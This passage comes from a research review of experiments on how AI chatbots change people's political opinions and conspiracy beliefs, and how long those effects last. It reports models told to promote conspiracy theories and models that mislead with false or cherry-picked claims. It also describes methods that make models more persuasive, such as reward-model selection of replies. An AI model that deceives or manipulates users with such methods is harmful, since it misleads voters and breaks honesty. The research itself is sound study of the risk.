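Models promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they debunked them, except under the accuracy rule, and participants in the first two experiments rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them. Debunking produced the largest changes more often. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour.

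Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds, partly because the model argued for the theory less often. In about 15 percent of conversations it did not really try, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Even when it did try, its effect was only 64 percent of the standard model's. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 followed the order to promote a theory in only about a fifth of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the rest, and belief fell by 14 points.

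A model can still mislead without saying anything false, by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. Belief rose by more than 10 points even in the most accurate quarter of the unrestricted conversations. Claude raised belief at least as much as Gemini or Grok, although the share of its claims that were false was about half as large, which also suggests that fabrication is not essential. People have little chance to check claims during a short conversation, so a claim that looks like evidence may persuade them as well as a true one.

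The new beliefs were easy to correct. Immediately after the first experiment, participants had another conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost 6 points below where it had started. However, this correction came within minutes and identified exactly which claims were false, and people misled outside the experiment would usually have neither advantage.

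Participants were also more cautious in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. With each of the three models that followed the instruction to promote the theory, it rose by fewer than 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Nobody published a post, but the result is another reason to distinguish a chatbot's effect on people's opinions from its effect on their behaviour.

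### From a factual belief to a political preference

A conspiracy belief answers a question of fact. Either explosives brought down the World Trade Center or they did not, and someone who accepts good evidence that they did not has little reason to go on believing it. A preference for a candidate also rests on beliefs about facts, but on many at once, combined with the voter's values and party loyalty. Losing one of those beliefs may make little difference. As a simple approximation,

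change in preference = change in belief × weight of that belief in the preference

If a conversation weakens one of a voter's beliefs by 12 points, the voter's rating of a candidate falls by 12 points if it depends on that belief alone, but by only 1.2 points if it depends equally on ten beliefs. A 2026 article by Yamil Velez, Patrick Liu and Scott Clifford examines what persuaders gain by targeting "attitude-relevant beliefs". A false belief can be easy to correct even when the voter's attitude doesn't depend on it.

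The Oregon mailing about abortion rights corrected a belief and changed votes, and its senders had chosen people to whom that fact should matter. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found a similar link between belief and prejudice. Debunking an antisemitic theory improved views of Jews among people who had viewed them unfavourably. Here too, the belief was a direct reason for the attitude.

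In other cases the link was weak or missing. Conversations about the Trump shooting reduced belief in a conspiracy but did not detectably increase trust in the official account. Conversations about Kirk's death increased that trust by 5.1 points but left support for political violence unchanged. The result on violence is weak evidence because very few participants supported it in the first place.

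Loyal partisans can still change their factual beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations with an AI reduced their confidence in those claims, and the reduction was largest among those who had been most confident. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans reject all unwelcome evidence, and it is consistent with Broockman and Kalla's finding that some Republicans responded to praise of Joe Biden. But a Republican who comes to doubt that the election was stolen still has their other reasons to vote Republican.

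However, the distinction between beliefs and preferences can't explain all the results. Chatbots have moved preferences on basic income, psychedelics and British policy questions by around 10 to 12 points, close to the lower of the two 2024 results for conspiracy beliefs. Preferences for presidential candidates have moved less, as the information account predicts.

If that account also holds for conspiracy believers, those who have already heard the counterarguments should change their beliefs less. *Just the Facts* only partly supports this. People who said they had often heard counterarguments did not change their beliefs detectably less than others, although the estimate is imprecise. Those who had found such arguments weak did change less. Perhaps many believers had heard disagreement but never a good answer to their own evidence.

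The American election experiment is the most direct reason not to treat the conspiracy results as evidence against the campaign findings. Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on both studies, and the formats were much the same, but the effect on preference between Harris and Trump was only about a tenth of the effect on conspiracy beliefs. If chatbots' success at debunking meant they could overturn any conviction, the election effect should have been larger.

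The choice of participants accounts for some of that difference. In the 2024 debunking experiments, everyone believed the theory the model argued against, and in the repeat of those experiments the average starting rating was about 81. Nearly everyone therefore had room to move a long way in the intended direction. Many participants in the election experiment had much less room, or none.

In elections, the other side can also reply. A second conversation more than reversed the effect of an earlier one that had promoted a conspiracy theory. This shows that a large immediate effect may matter little once someone replies, although the second conversation could reveal that the first had been dishonest, which a rival campaign can't always do.

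## What makes a model more persuasive

Telling a chatbot not to use evidence or reasoned argument removed about two-thirds of its effect on conspiracy beliefs. A persuader could also use a different model, train it to persuade, or give it information about the person it is talking to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared these options in the study behind the British policy results. The study collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the instructions, the training and the use of personal information to estimate how much each one added.

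### Larger models

A common measure of a model's scale is its compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into its initial training. The smallest model in the British study had half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The largest, Grok-3, took an estimated 64,000 times as much compute. Across all the models, the best-fitting line was

effect = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute)

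where *a* is a constant that sets the height of the line. The logarithm rises by one whenever compute grows tenfold, so each tenfold increase adds 1.59 scale points (1.07 to 2.13), and each doubling adds about half a point. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues put the effect of the most advanced models of early 2025 at 10.6 points. The line then predicts 10.6 + 1.59 = 12.2 points for a model with ten times their compute, and 10.6 + 2 × 1.59 = 13.8 points for one with a hundred times. The second step adds the same 1.6 points as the first but takes ten times as much additional compute.

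The relationship was clearest where little except size varied. The researchers took open models, which anyone can download and retrain, and gave them all the same training in ordinary conversation. Among these, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). Among models that companies had finished with their own methods, it added only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Four of them show why the trend is unclear:

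| Model | Estimated compute (GPT-4o = 1) | Effect (scale points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 |

The fitted line relating compute to persuasiveness predicts that Grok-3 would be 1.7 points more persuasive than GPT-4o. Grok-3 was actually slightly more persuasive than the August version of GPT-4o and 2.7 points less persuasive than the March version. The two versions presumably had the same compute and differed only in post-training, the later stage that shapes how a finished model behaves. In a direct comparison, the March version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version, a gain that would take about 160 times the compute on the fitted line.

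Size may still matter among commercial models. The interval for that group includes the overall line's 1.59 points, the companies don't publish their compute, and these models covered a narrower range of sizes than the open ones. But a forecast of 13.8 points relies on the overall line continuing to hold for commercial models, where the evidence for it is weakest.

An earlier experiment on static messages seems at first to contradict the link between model size and persuasion. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), some of the same researchers had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American issues. They assigned 25,982 people to read a model's message, a human one or nothing. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models tested, were not significantly more persuasive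 than an open model with 7 billion parameters.

The two studies agree more than the title suggests, because a logarithmic line also has diminishing returns. Each additional point requires a larger increase in scale than the last. The studies differ on the largest models, because the curve that best fitted the static messages levels off. Extending that curve from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters gives a projected gain of less than one point, and extending it to 30 trillion gives a total gain of only 1.25 points.

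Persuasiveness probably levels off with model size because writing 200 words for one side of an argument is an easy task. Researchers in the single-message study scored each message on whether it was coherent, kept to the subject and argued the assigned position. Small models often failed, while the strongest had perfect scores. Once the researchers adjusted for these scores, size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. They had not planned this analysis, and it can't prove that coherence was the cause. Persuasiveness may keep rising with size in conversations, which are harder because the model has to answer objections it could not foresee. But some of the increase with size in the British study may come from very small models that could barely hold a conversation.

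Compute is also an imperfect measure of ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia AI in which more generally capable models were better at persuading people on nine controversial topics. This is compatible with the weak trend in compute, because post-training also makes models more capable. But capable models still differ in how persuasive they are. In the November 2025 experiment reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 16.7 percent of people's positions on the minimum wage, compared with 14.5 percent for GPT-5, 13.6 for Gemini 3 and 10.7 for Grok 4. Each figure has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so only the gap between Grok and the others, especially Claude, is reasonably secure.

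### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried two kinds of persuasion post-training. In one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. In the other, they trained a separate reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

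Training open models by imitation increased their effect by 0.26 points, a gain indistinguishable from zero. Using a reward model to choose among their drafts added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. The reward model added only 0.63 points to the commercial models' effect of 9.8, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

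In the experiment reported in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), fine-tuning a small model, or training the model itself further, on persuasive conversations added almost nothing to its persuasiveness. The small model had help from a reward model that picked its replies, which was a version of GPT-4o trained through OpenAI's own service. It also had help from tens of thousands of recorded conversations, which few campaigns possess. These results are narrower than Kobi Hackenburg's claim that fine-tuning can make "very small, widely-available models" as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

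The reward model compared only drafts written under the same instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues expect it would do better if it could also choose between different styles of argument.

### Instructions

For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight instructions. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or imitate deep canvassing. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, an estimated gain of 2.29 points (1.84 to 2.75). The next-best instruction gained 1.37 points. The moral-values and deep-canvassing instructions did significantly worse than the basic one, although deep canvassing depends on sympathetic listening at the doorstep and may be much less effective in a chat.

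Chen, Kalla and Le copied the information instruction word for word and found no overall gain. The instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Claude and Grok were up to about 3 points more persuasive with it, but those gains were small relative to their margins of error. The drop for GPT-4.1 is the clearest result because its estimates are fairly precise.

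Chen, Kalla and Le suggest that whether the information instruction helps depends on what a model does without it. Without the instruction, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by calling a state representative, and conversations with more of these appeals changed people's views more. That correlation doesn't show that calls to action persuade, since a chatbot is more likely to propose a next step to someone who is already being persuaded. Chen, Kalla and Le also tested only two issues, while the British study covered hundreds. The information instruction made the average conversation in the British study more persuasive, but a campaign would have to test it on the model it meant to use.

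### Information about the person

Personalization added less than any of these. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it. For others, they used such information, along with details such as age, gender and party, in the imitation training or the reward model. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. The study was large enough to detect a gain this small, but smaller experiments like those of Argyle and colleagues were not.

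The gain may be so small partly because the model already tailors every conversation to some extent. A person who writes that a policy would cost too much gets an answer about cost. The personalization effect in this study is only the added gain from knowing more about the person in advance.

Knowledge about the user could matter more when someone talks with a chatbot every day. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Tailored to you*, using relationship advice instead of politics. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking with a model about their relationships. One group's chatbot had no record of earlier conversations, another's received summaries of them, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality.

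People felt closer to the chatbot each day and thought it more competent and useful, at about the same rate in all three groups. After the first session, people with a personalized chatbot were less inclined to take its advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a stranger who seems to know you can feel intrusive. But on the first day the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember, so its users were probably reacting to the effects of its instructions to personalize replies. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every group, fastest in the questionnaire group.

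Being familiar with a chatbot may therefore make people more receptive to it than the chatbot's knowledge of them does. But this experiment didn't include a persuader promoting a position, and it doesn't show that people who trust a chatbot about their friends will also trust it about political issues such as taxes.

### More claims, less accuracy

According to Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, the successful methods share a high density of information. They had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the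 variation in effects across all conditions in the study, and 75 percent among models finished by their developers.

The researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction that produces more facts also changes other things. Judging by their figures, the number of claims doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The reward model led open models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The rest presumably came from which arguments the reward model selected or how the chatbot presented them.

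Many of the additional claims were wrong. A model with web search rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of human fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). But the more persuasive versions generally did worse:

| Comparison | Accurate claims, less persuasive version | Accurate claims, more persuasive version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025): other instructions or information | 78% | 62% |
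| GPT-4.5, second experiment: other instructions or information | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment: other instructions or information | 82% | 72% |

The share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower for the March version of GPT-4o than for the less persuasive August version. The reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while imitation training, which had no effect on persuasion, raised it by 4.9 points.

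Falsehoods might themselves persuade people, or they might only be a by-product of making so many claims. To test this, the researchers told one Llama model to make up information. This did not make it more persuasive (−0.7 points, not significant), but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole study, though, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The conspiracy experiments with Claude, Gemini and Grok also suggest that falsehoods are not what persuades people.

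Finally, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining the best model, training, instructions and personal information. They picked the best combinations using one part of the data and measured their effect in another, so lucky results would not inflate the estimate. The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.1 points. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30 percent, or roughly seven, were inaccurate. Conversations in the average condition contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate.

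### Models against champion debaters

If a large supply of facts is what persuades people, a model should beat even skilled human persuaders, who can't recall and type facts as fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants chatted about one of ten policies with either a person or a model, without knowing which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The researchers gave the persuasive models the information instruction from the earlier study.

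The researchers made an unusual effort to find strong human opponents for the models. In a four-round tournament, 1,154 online workers competed to change people's minds, and the researchers invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had at least reached the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policies everybody would argue about and had about eight paid hours to research them. Debaters and tournament winners earned more per conversation the more persuasive they were relative to the models, and the best persuader in each group won £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm, and the median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations.

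| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (scale points) | Models' lead (scale points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models moved opinion by about 13 points on average. Their lead over the coached debaters comes only from the second experiment, where the models' effect was slightly above 13 points. No human persuader in the first two experiments had a larger effect than the models' average, and the best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

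The models' lead was larger among participants who knew little about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). The information account of campaign effects predicts this pattern, though the difference is modest.

Coaching did not clearly make the debaters more persuasive. They spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the model that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the model would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by 1.0 point, which could be chance (−0.5 to 2.5).

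### A model held to human speed

A human debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore added models that had to keep replies to about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. Under these limits, the models' effect fell by 4.2 points and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6).

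Participants rated the slowed models about 12 points lower, out of 100, for the strength of their arguments and for how much participants learned from them. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell about half as much, and the models seemed more human. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and machine persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in effects. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found that models had no significant advantage over people.

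This is better evidence for information density than the British study, because the researchers directly limited how much a model could write. But they limited length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The slowed models also matched the debaters only message by message, as their conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters.

The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness here either. The increase that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report implies that the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as slowed models that made 12. Skilled people seem to persuade more with each claim, and a model makes up for this by making more claims.

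The rules of the experiment also widened the gap in quantity. To keep out text written by AI, the researchers disabled copy and paste, and people could not type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign could give its volunteers a file of prepared paragraphs. The canvassers were used to speaking with people face to face. The experiments show that models beat experts who have to type every word themselves, but not how models would compare in speech or with somebody the listener knows and trusts.

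Participants were poor at telling when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. Their impression that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

### Charitable donations

The fourth experiment tested whether the lead in changing opinions extended to charitable donations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, and 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person (1.5 to 11.6) and the model by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0).

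Most of the model's lead over canvassers came from larger gifts. People who talked with the model were 6 percentage points more likely to donate, and those who did gave 13 pence more on average.

In the petition experiments, information about the issue changed opinions but produced the fewest extra signatures. This result may differ because the researchers told the model to explain what a donation would achieve in practice, which gives people a reason to act as well as to agree. They tested no other instruction, so this is a guess. Participants also rated the model higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions about its methods, including how much it had stirred their emotions. Such uniform ratings suggest that people who felt convinced rated it highly on everything.

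The sums were also much smaller than in the canvassers' usual work. AppcoUK's past donors gave an average of about £36 each, and a method that gets people to give 20 pence of an unexpected bonus may not get them to give that much.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

People who already agree with a position have little room to move, but initial opponents moved 26 points, which shows that the average effect is well below what a 100-point scale allows. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, the first version of the single-message study, put the ceiling for static messages at about 12 points but said that models trained to persuade might exceed it.

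How much people can read may limit how persuasive a model can be in conversation. Cutting a model from 37 claims to 12 reduced its effect by 4.2 points. If every claim were worth the 0.30 points estimated in the British study, the drop would have been 7.5 points, so later claims seem to add less than early ones. If each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, that amount is about 2.6 points, and a model already making 37 claims would have to make 74 to gain another 2.6. At full speed, the models already wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes most people around eight minutes to read, and more words would help only if people kept reading.

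Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also mention that ever larger models are costly and that human psychology may set a hard limit on persuasion. They think the most important constraint is whether people will sit through long political conversations without being paid.

Past results don't clearly show whether models are approaching a limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees a clear trajectory from models that matched ordinary people to models that beat the best experts. But part of this apparent progress comes from letting models write as much as they can, since a model held to human length and speed only matches a good debater. Many of the earlier comparisons also used static messages.

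Velez and colleagues made the comparison least affected by such differences. Before their eight-week experiment, they had 1,000 people either have an unrelated conversation or talk with one of two recent models that argued against their view of basic income. DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The gap suggests that differences between models still matter in 2026 and that DeepSeek V3.2, at least, could have been more persuasive.

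Sonnet 5 is the newest model in any of these experiments. The contests with human experts used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released more capable models, which these experiments did not test.

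## How much of the effect survives

Researchers measured nearly all the effects described so far within minutes of the conversation. Voters may not act on a changed opinion for weeks or months, so it matters how much of the change remains by then. To find out, researchers ask the same people the same questions again later. The surviving share is the effect at this follow-up divided by the immediate effect.

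### After one month and after ten

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recontacted people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o or read one of its messages. Lin and colleagues waited slightly longer to recontact the Americans who had talked about Harris and Trump. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed people a median of ten months after they had chatted with models, debaters, canvassers or ordinary online workers. The effects below are in scale points, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the later ones.

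| Persuasion | Follow-up | People | Immediate effect | Later effect | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversation, ten policies | 1 month | several thousand | 8.8 | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.2) | 36% |
| GPT-4o conversation, wider set of policies | 1 month | several thousand | 9.0 | 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6) | 42% |
| GPT-4o static message | 1 month | several thousand | 6.1 | 3.0 (1.5 to 4.5) | 50% |
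| Gap between pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots | over 1 month | about 1,900 | 2.9 | about 0.8, not significant | 26% |
| Newer models, ten policies | 5 to 10 months | 2,782 in all | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders, same policies | 5 to 10 months | 2,782 in all | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, people were still 3 to 4 points closer to the position it argued for than the control group was. People who had only read a 200-word message were also 3 points closer. The advantage of conversations over messages fell from 2.9 points to about 0.1. The estimate of that drop is imprecise (0.5 to 5.2 points), so conversations may keep a small advantage, but their 50 percent advantage over messages applies only to the day of the experiment.

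For the American election, Lin and colleagues report that slightly more than a third of the effect survived, compared with 26 percent in the table. They estimated this by testing how well each person's change during the conversation predicted their change at the follow-up. The coefficient was 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44), so someone who moved 10 points during the conversation would still be 3.4 points from their starting position a month later. The researchers preregistered this method and chose it because it gives a more precise estimate. In their simulations, it recovered the true share every time.

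However, random assignment did not determine how far each person moved, so the coefficient is a correlation. The simulations also assume that people's answers before and after the conversation contain no random error. Suppose a conversation changes nothing, and a voter whose real position is 40 marks 36 before it and 41 after it. At the follow-up, the voter will probably mark something near 40, and will seem to have moved 5 points and kept 4 of them. Adjusting for the first answer, as Lin and colleagues do, doesn't solve this. If all three answers are equally noisy measures of a stable opinion, the coefficient can come close to 0.5 even when the chatbot has had no effect.

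The 26 percent comes from comparing the two randomly assigned groups, which avoids the problem but gives a very imprecise estimate. The answers about voting show how imprecise it is. At the follow-up, the gap between the chatbots in votes for Harris was 3.0 percentage points (0.4 to 5.5), almost the same as on the day, but the gap in votes for Trump had fallen from 2.2 points to 0.0 (−2.6 to 2.6). There is no obvious reason for one effect to last in full and the other to disappear, so the difference is probably chance.

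After ten months, the models' lead over human persuaders had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4). The models seem to have kept a larger share of their initial effect, but the true shares may be equal, because the interval for human persuaders extends to 1.9 points, about a quarter of their initial effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not preregister this follow-up, but they analysed it with the statistical models preregistered for the main experiments.

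About four and a half months later, they also gave the people who had been able to donate to Save the Children a new £1 bonus to keep or share. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The model's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence on the day to 1.4 pence (−2.2 to 5.0). This doesn't show that generosity fades faster than opinion, because if 14 percent of the lead had survived, as with opinions, it would have been about 2 pence, well inside the interval. An effect on a one-off act, such as a gift or a signature, also only has to last until the person acts, and the charity keeps what people gave the first time.

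Small follow-ups can easily overstate or understate how much of an effect survives. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026), 554 British people talked with a model in one of several ways or read a flyer, and 521 answered again two weeks later. In the most effective conversation, people played a displaced person in a story. This raised support for refugees by 7.7 points on the day and 5.9 after two weeks (−0.2 to 12.1), and support for refugee policies by 7.6 points on the day and 9.6 after two weeks (0.7 to 18.5). Taken literally, 77 percent of the first effect survived and 126 percent of the second. Neither later effect was significant after correction for multiple tests, and Bashardoust and colleagues calculate that they would need about 200 people in each group, roughly twice as many as they had. *Brief chatbot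 interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports an effect on moral judgments that was no smaller after two weeks, but only 45 people were in that comparison.

### Television, newspaper articles and doorstep conversations

The effect of television advertising fades much faster than this. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports a January 2006 experiment with the re-election campaign of Texas governor Rick Perry, which spent about $2 million on the advertising involved. The researchers randomized when the advertisements started and how often they ran in 18 media markets, and polled voters every day. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points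 higher in weeks when the advertisements ran, but their effect the following week was −0.17 points. At the heaviest volume, the campaign paid less than $5 for each voter it won over, but little of the effect remained a week or two later.

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, measured how the effect of advertising faded day by day, though without an experiment. They matched the advertising in each media market during the 2000 presidential race to interviews with about 12,000 people. Advertisements lost half their effect in about four days, but roughly 5 to 10 percent remained after six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor and Congress, advertisements had a larger effect at first, but lost half of it within one or two days and left nothing that Hill and colleagues could detect. The effects of the early campaign contact that Kalla and Broockman studied had also mostly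 worn off by the later surveys.

These advertisements lasted seconds, and the voters who saw them later saw the other side's. A newspaper opinion article is a closer human equivalent to a model's message. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) tested five of them. Reading one moved opinion on its subject by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 8 points out of 100, and the effect lasted at least a month.

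The effects of deep canvassing last longer still. The canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences, listens without judging and tells a personal story in return. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla reported that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes three later field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with voters about transgender people and unauthorized immigrants. The effect was small, about 0.08 SD, but it lasted at least four months.

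If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, an effect of 0.08 SD is 2.4 points, about as much as remained ten months after the conversations with models. The canvassers achieved this with people who had answered the door, while the people who talked to models were paid to do so. The canvassers had no detectable effect when they used arguments alone, whereas a model's immediate effect seems to depend heavily on how many facts it supplies. Deep canvassing deals with prejudice, but most of the chatbots argued about policy. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same subject over several months.

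### The shape of the decay

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that an effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9 points after ten months, so about 14 percent survived. Much less would have remained if the effect had kept shrinking at the rate other studies suggest for the first month. Suppose 39 percent survives the first month, midway between the two British estimates for conversations, and 39 percent of the remainder survives each month after that. The share left at ten months would be 0.39¹⁰, or about 0.008 percent, which would reduce 12.9 points to about a thousandth of a point.

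A curve with a lasting part fits both figures:

surviving share = 0.14 + 0.86 × e^(−1.24t)

Here 14 percent of the effect never fades, and the other 86 percent halves about every 17 days. After one month, the fading part has fallen to 25 percent of the original effect, leaving 39 percent in total. After ten months, the fading part is almost gone, and the total is 14 percent.

This curve is only an illustration, because its two points come from different studies. The one-month figure is for GPT-4o, and the ten-month figure is for mostly newer models that held longer conversations about other policies. If the effect of those longer conversations faded more slowly but had no lasting part, a steady loss of 18 percent a month would also leave 14 percent after ten months. The ten-month figure is also uncertain, and its interval corresponds to a surviving share of about 3 to 26 percent.

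Even if both points are right, other curves also pass through them. One is (1 + 6.4t)^(−0.47), which falls more and more slowly but never levels off. The table compares the three curves.

| Time since the conversation | Same proportion lost each month | Lasting part | Ever slower decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 62% | 60% | 51% |
| 1 month | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 2 months | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| 4 months | 2% | 15% | 21% |
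| 10 months | under 0.01% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 years | practically 0 | 14% | 9% |

Hill and colleagues had the same difficulty with advertisements. Their estimates of the effect's half-life in the presidential race ranged from 2 to 11 days, depending on the curve they fitted. They preferred curves that drop steeply and then flatten, because simpler comparisons of recent and older advertisements had already shown that pattern. This gives some support to the idea that the effects of chatbot conversations fade in a similar way. Surveying the same people several times, for instance after one, two and four months, when the curves differ most, would give better evidence.

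### Why part of a changed opinion might last

Hill and colleagues attribute the two speeds to two ways of forming an opinion. Some people form an opinion when asked, from whatever comes to mind, so a message affects them only while they remember it. Other people revise their overall judgment as they hear each argument and store the result, so the new opinion can last after they forget the argument. If most people respond in the first way and a minority in the second, the average effect will drop quickly and then level off.

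In an experiment by Dennis Chong and James Druckman, which Hill and colleagues describe, strong arguments about urban growth changed people's opinions, but most of the change had disappeared 21 days later. The effect lasted only among the small group who scored highest on a test of how much they like to think things through.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found no sign that language models kept a smaller share of their effect than human persuaders did. They had considered the possibility that a chatbot's effect might fade faster, because its long, instant messages leave readers less time to weigh each argument than a person's shorter, slower ones.

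How long the effect lasts may also depend on the kind of opinion. Belief in a conspiracy theory had not detectably recovered two months after the first debunking experiment. Someone who has learned why a theory is false can keep that conclusion without remembering the details. But someone persuaded about a tax or a candidate is gradually reminded, in everyday life, of the considerations that the chatbot left out.

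The surviving 14 percent is an average, so it doesn't show who kept the change. If one person in seven kept all of it and the rest returned to their original views, a campaign would have made a small number of lasting converts.

### People who do not come back

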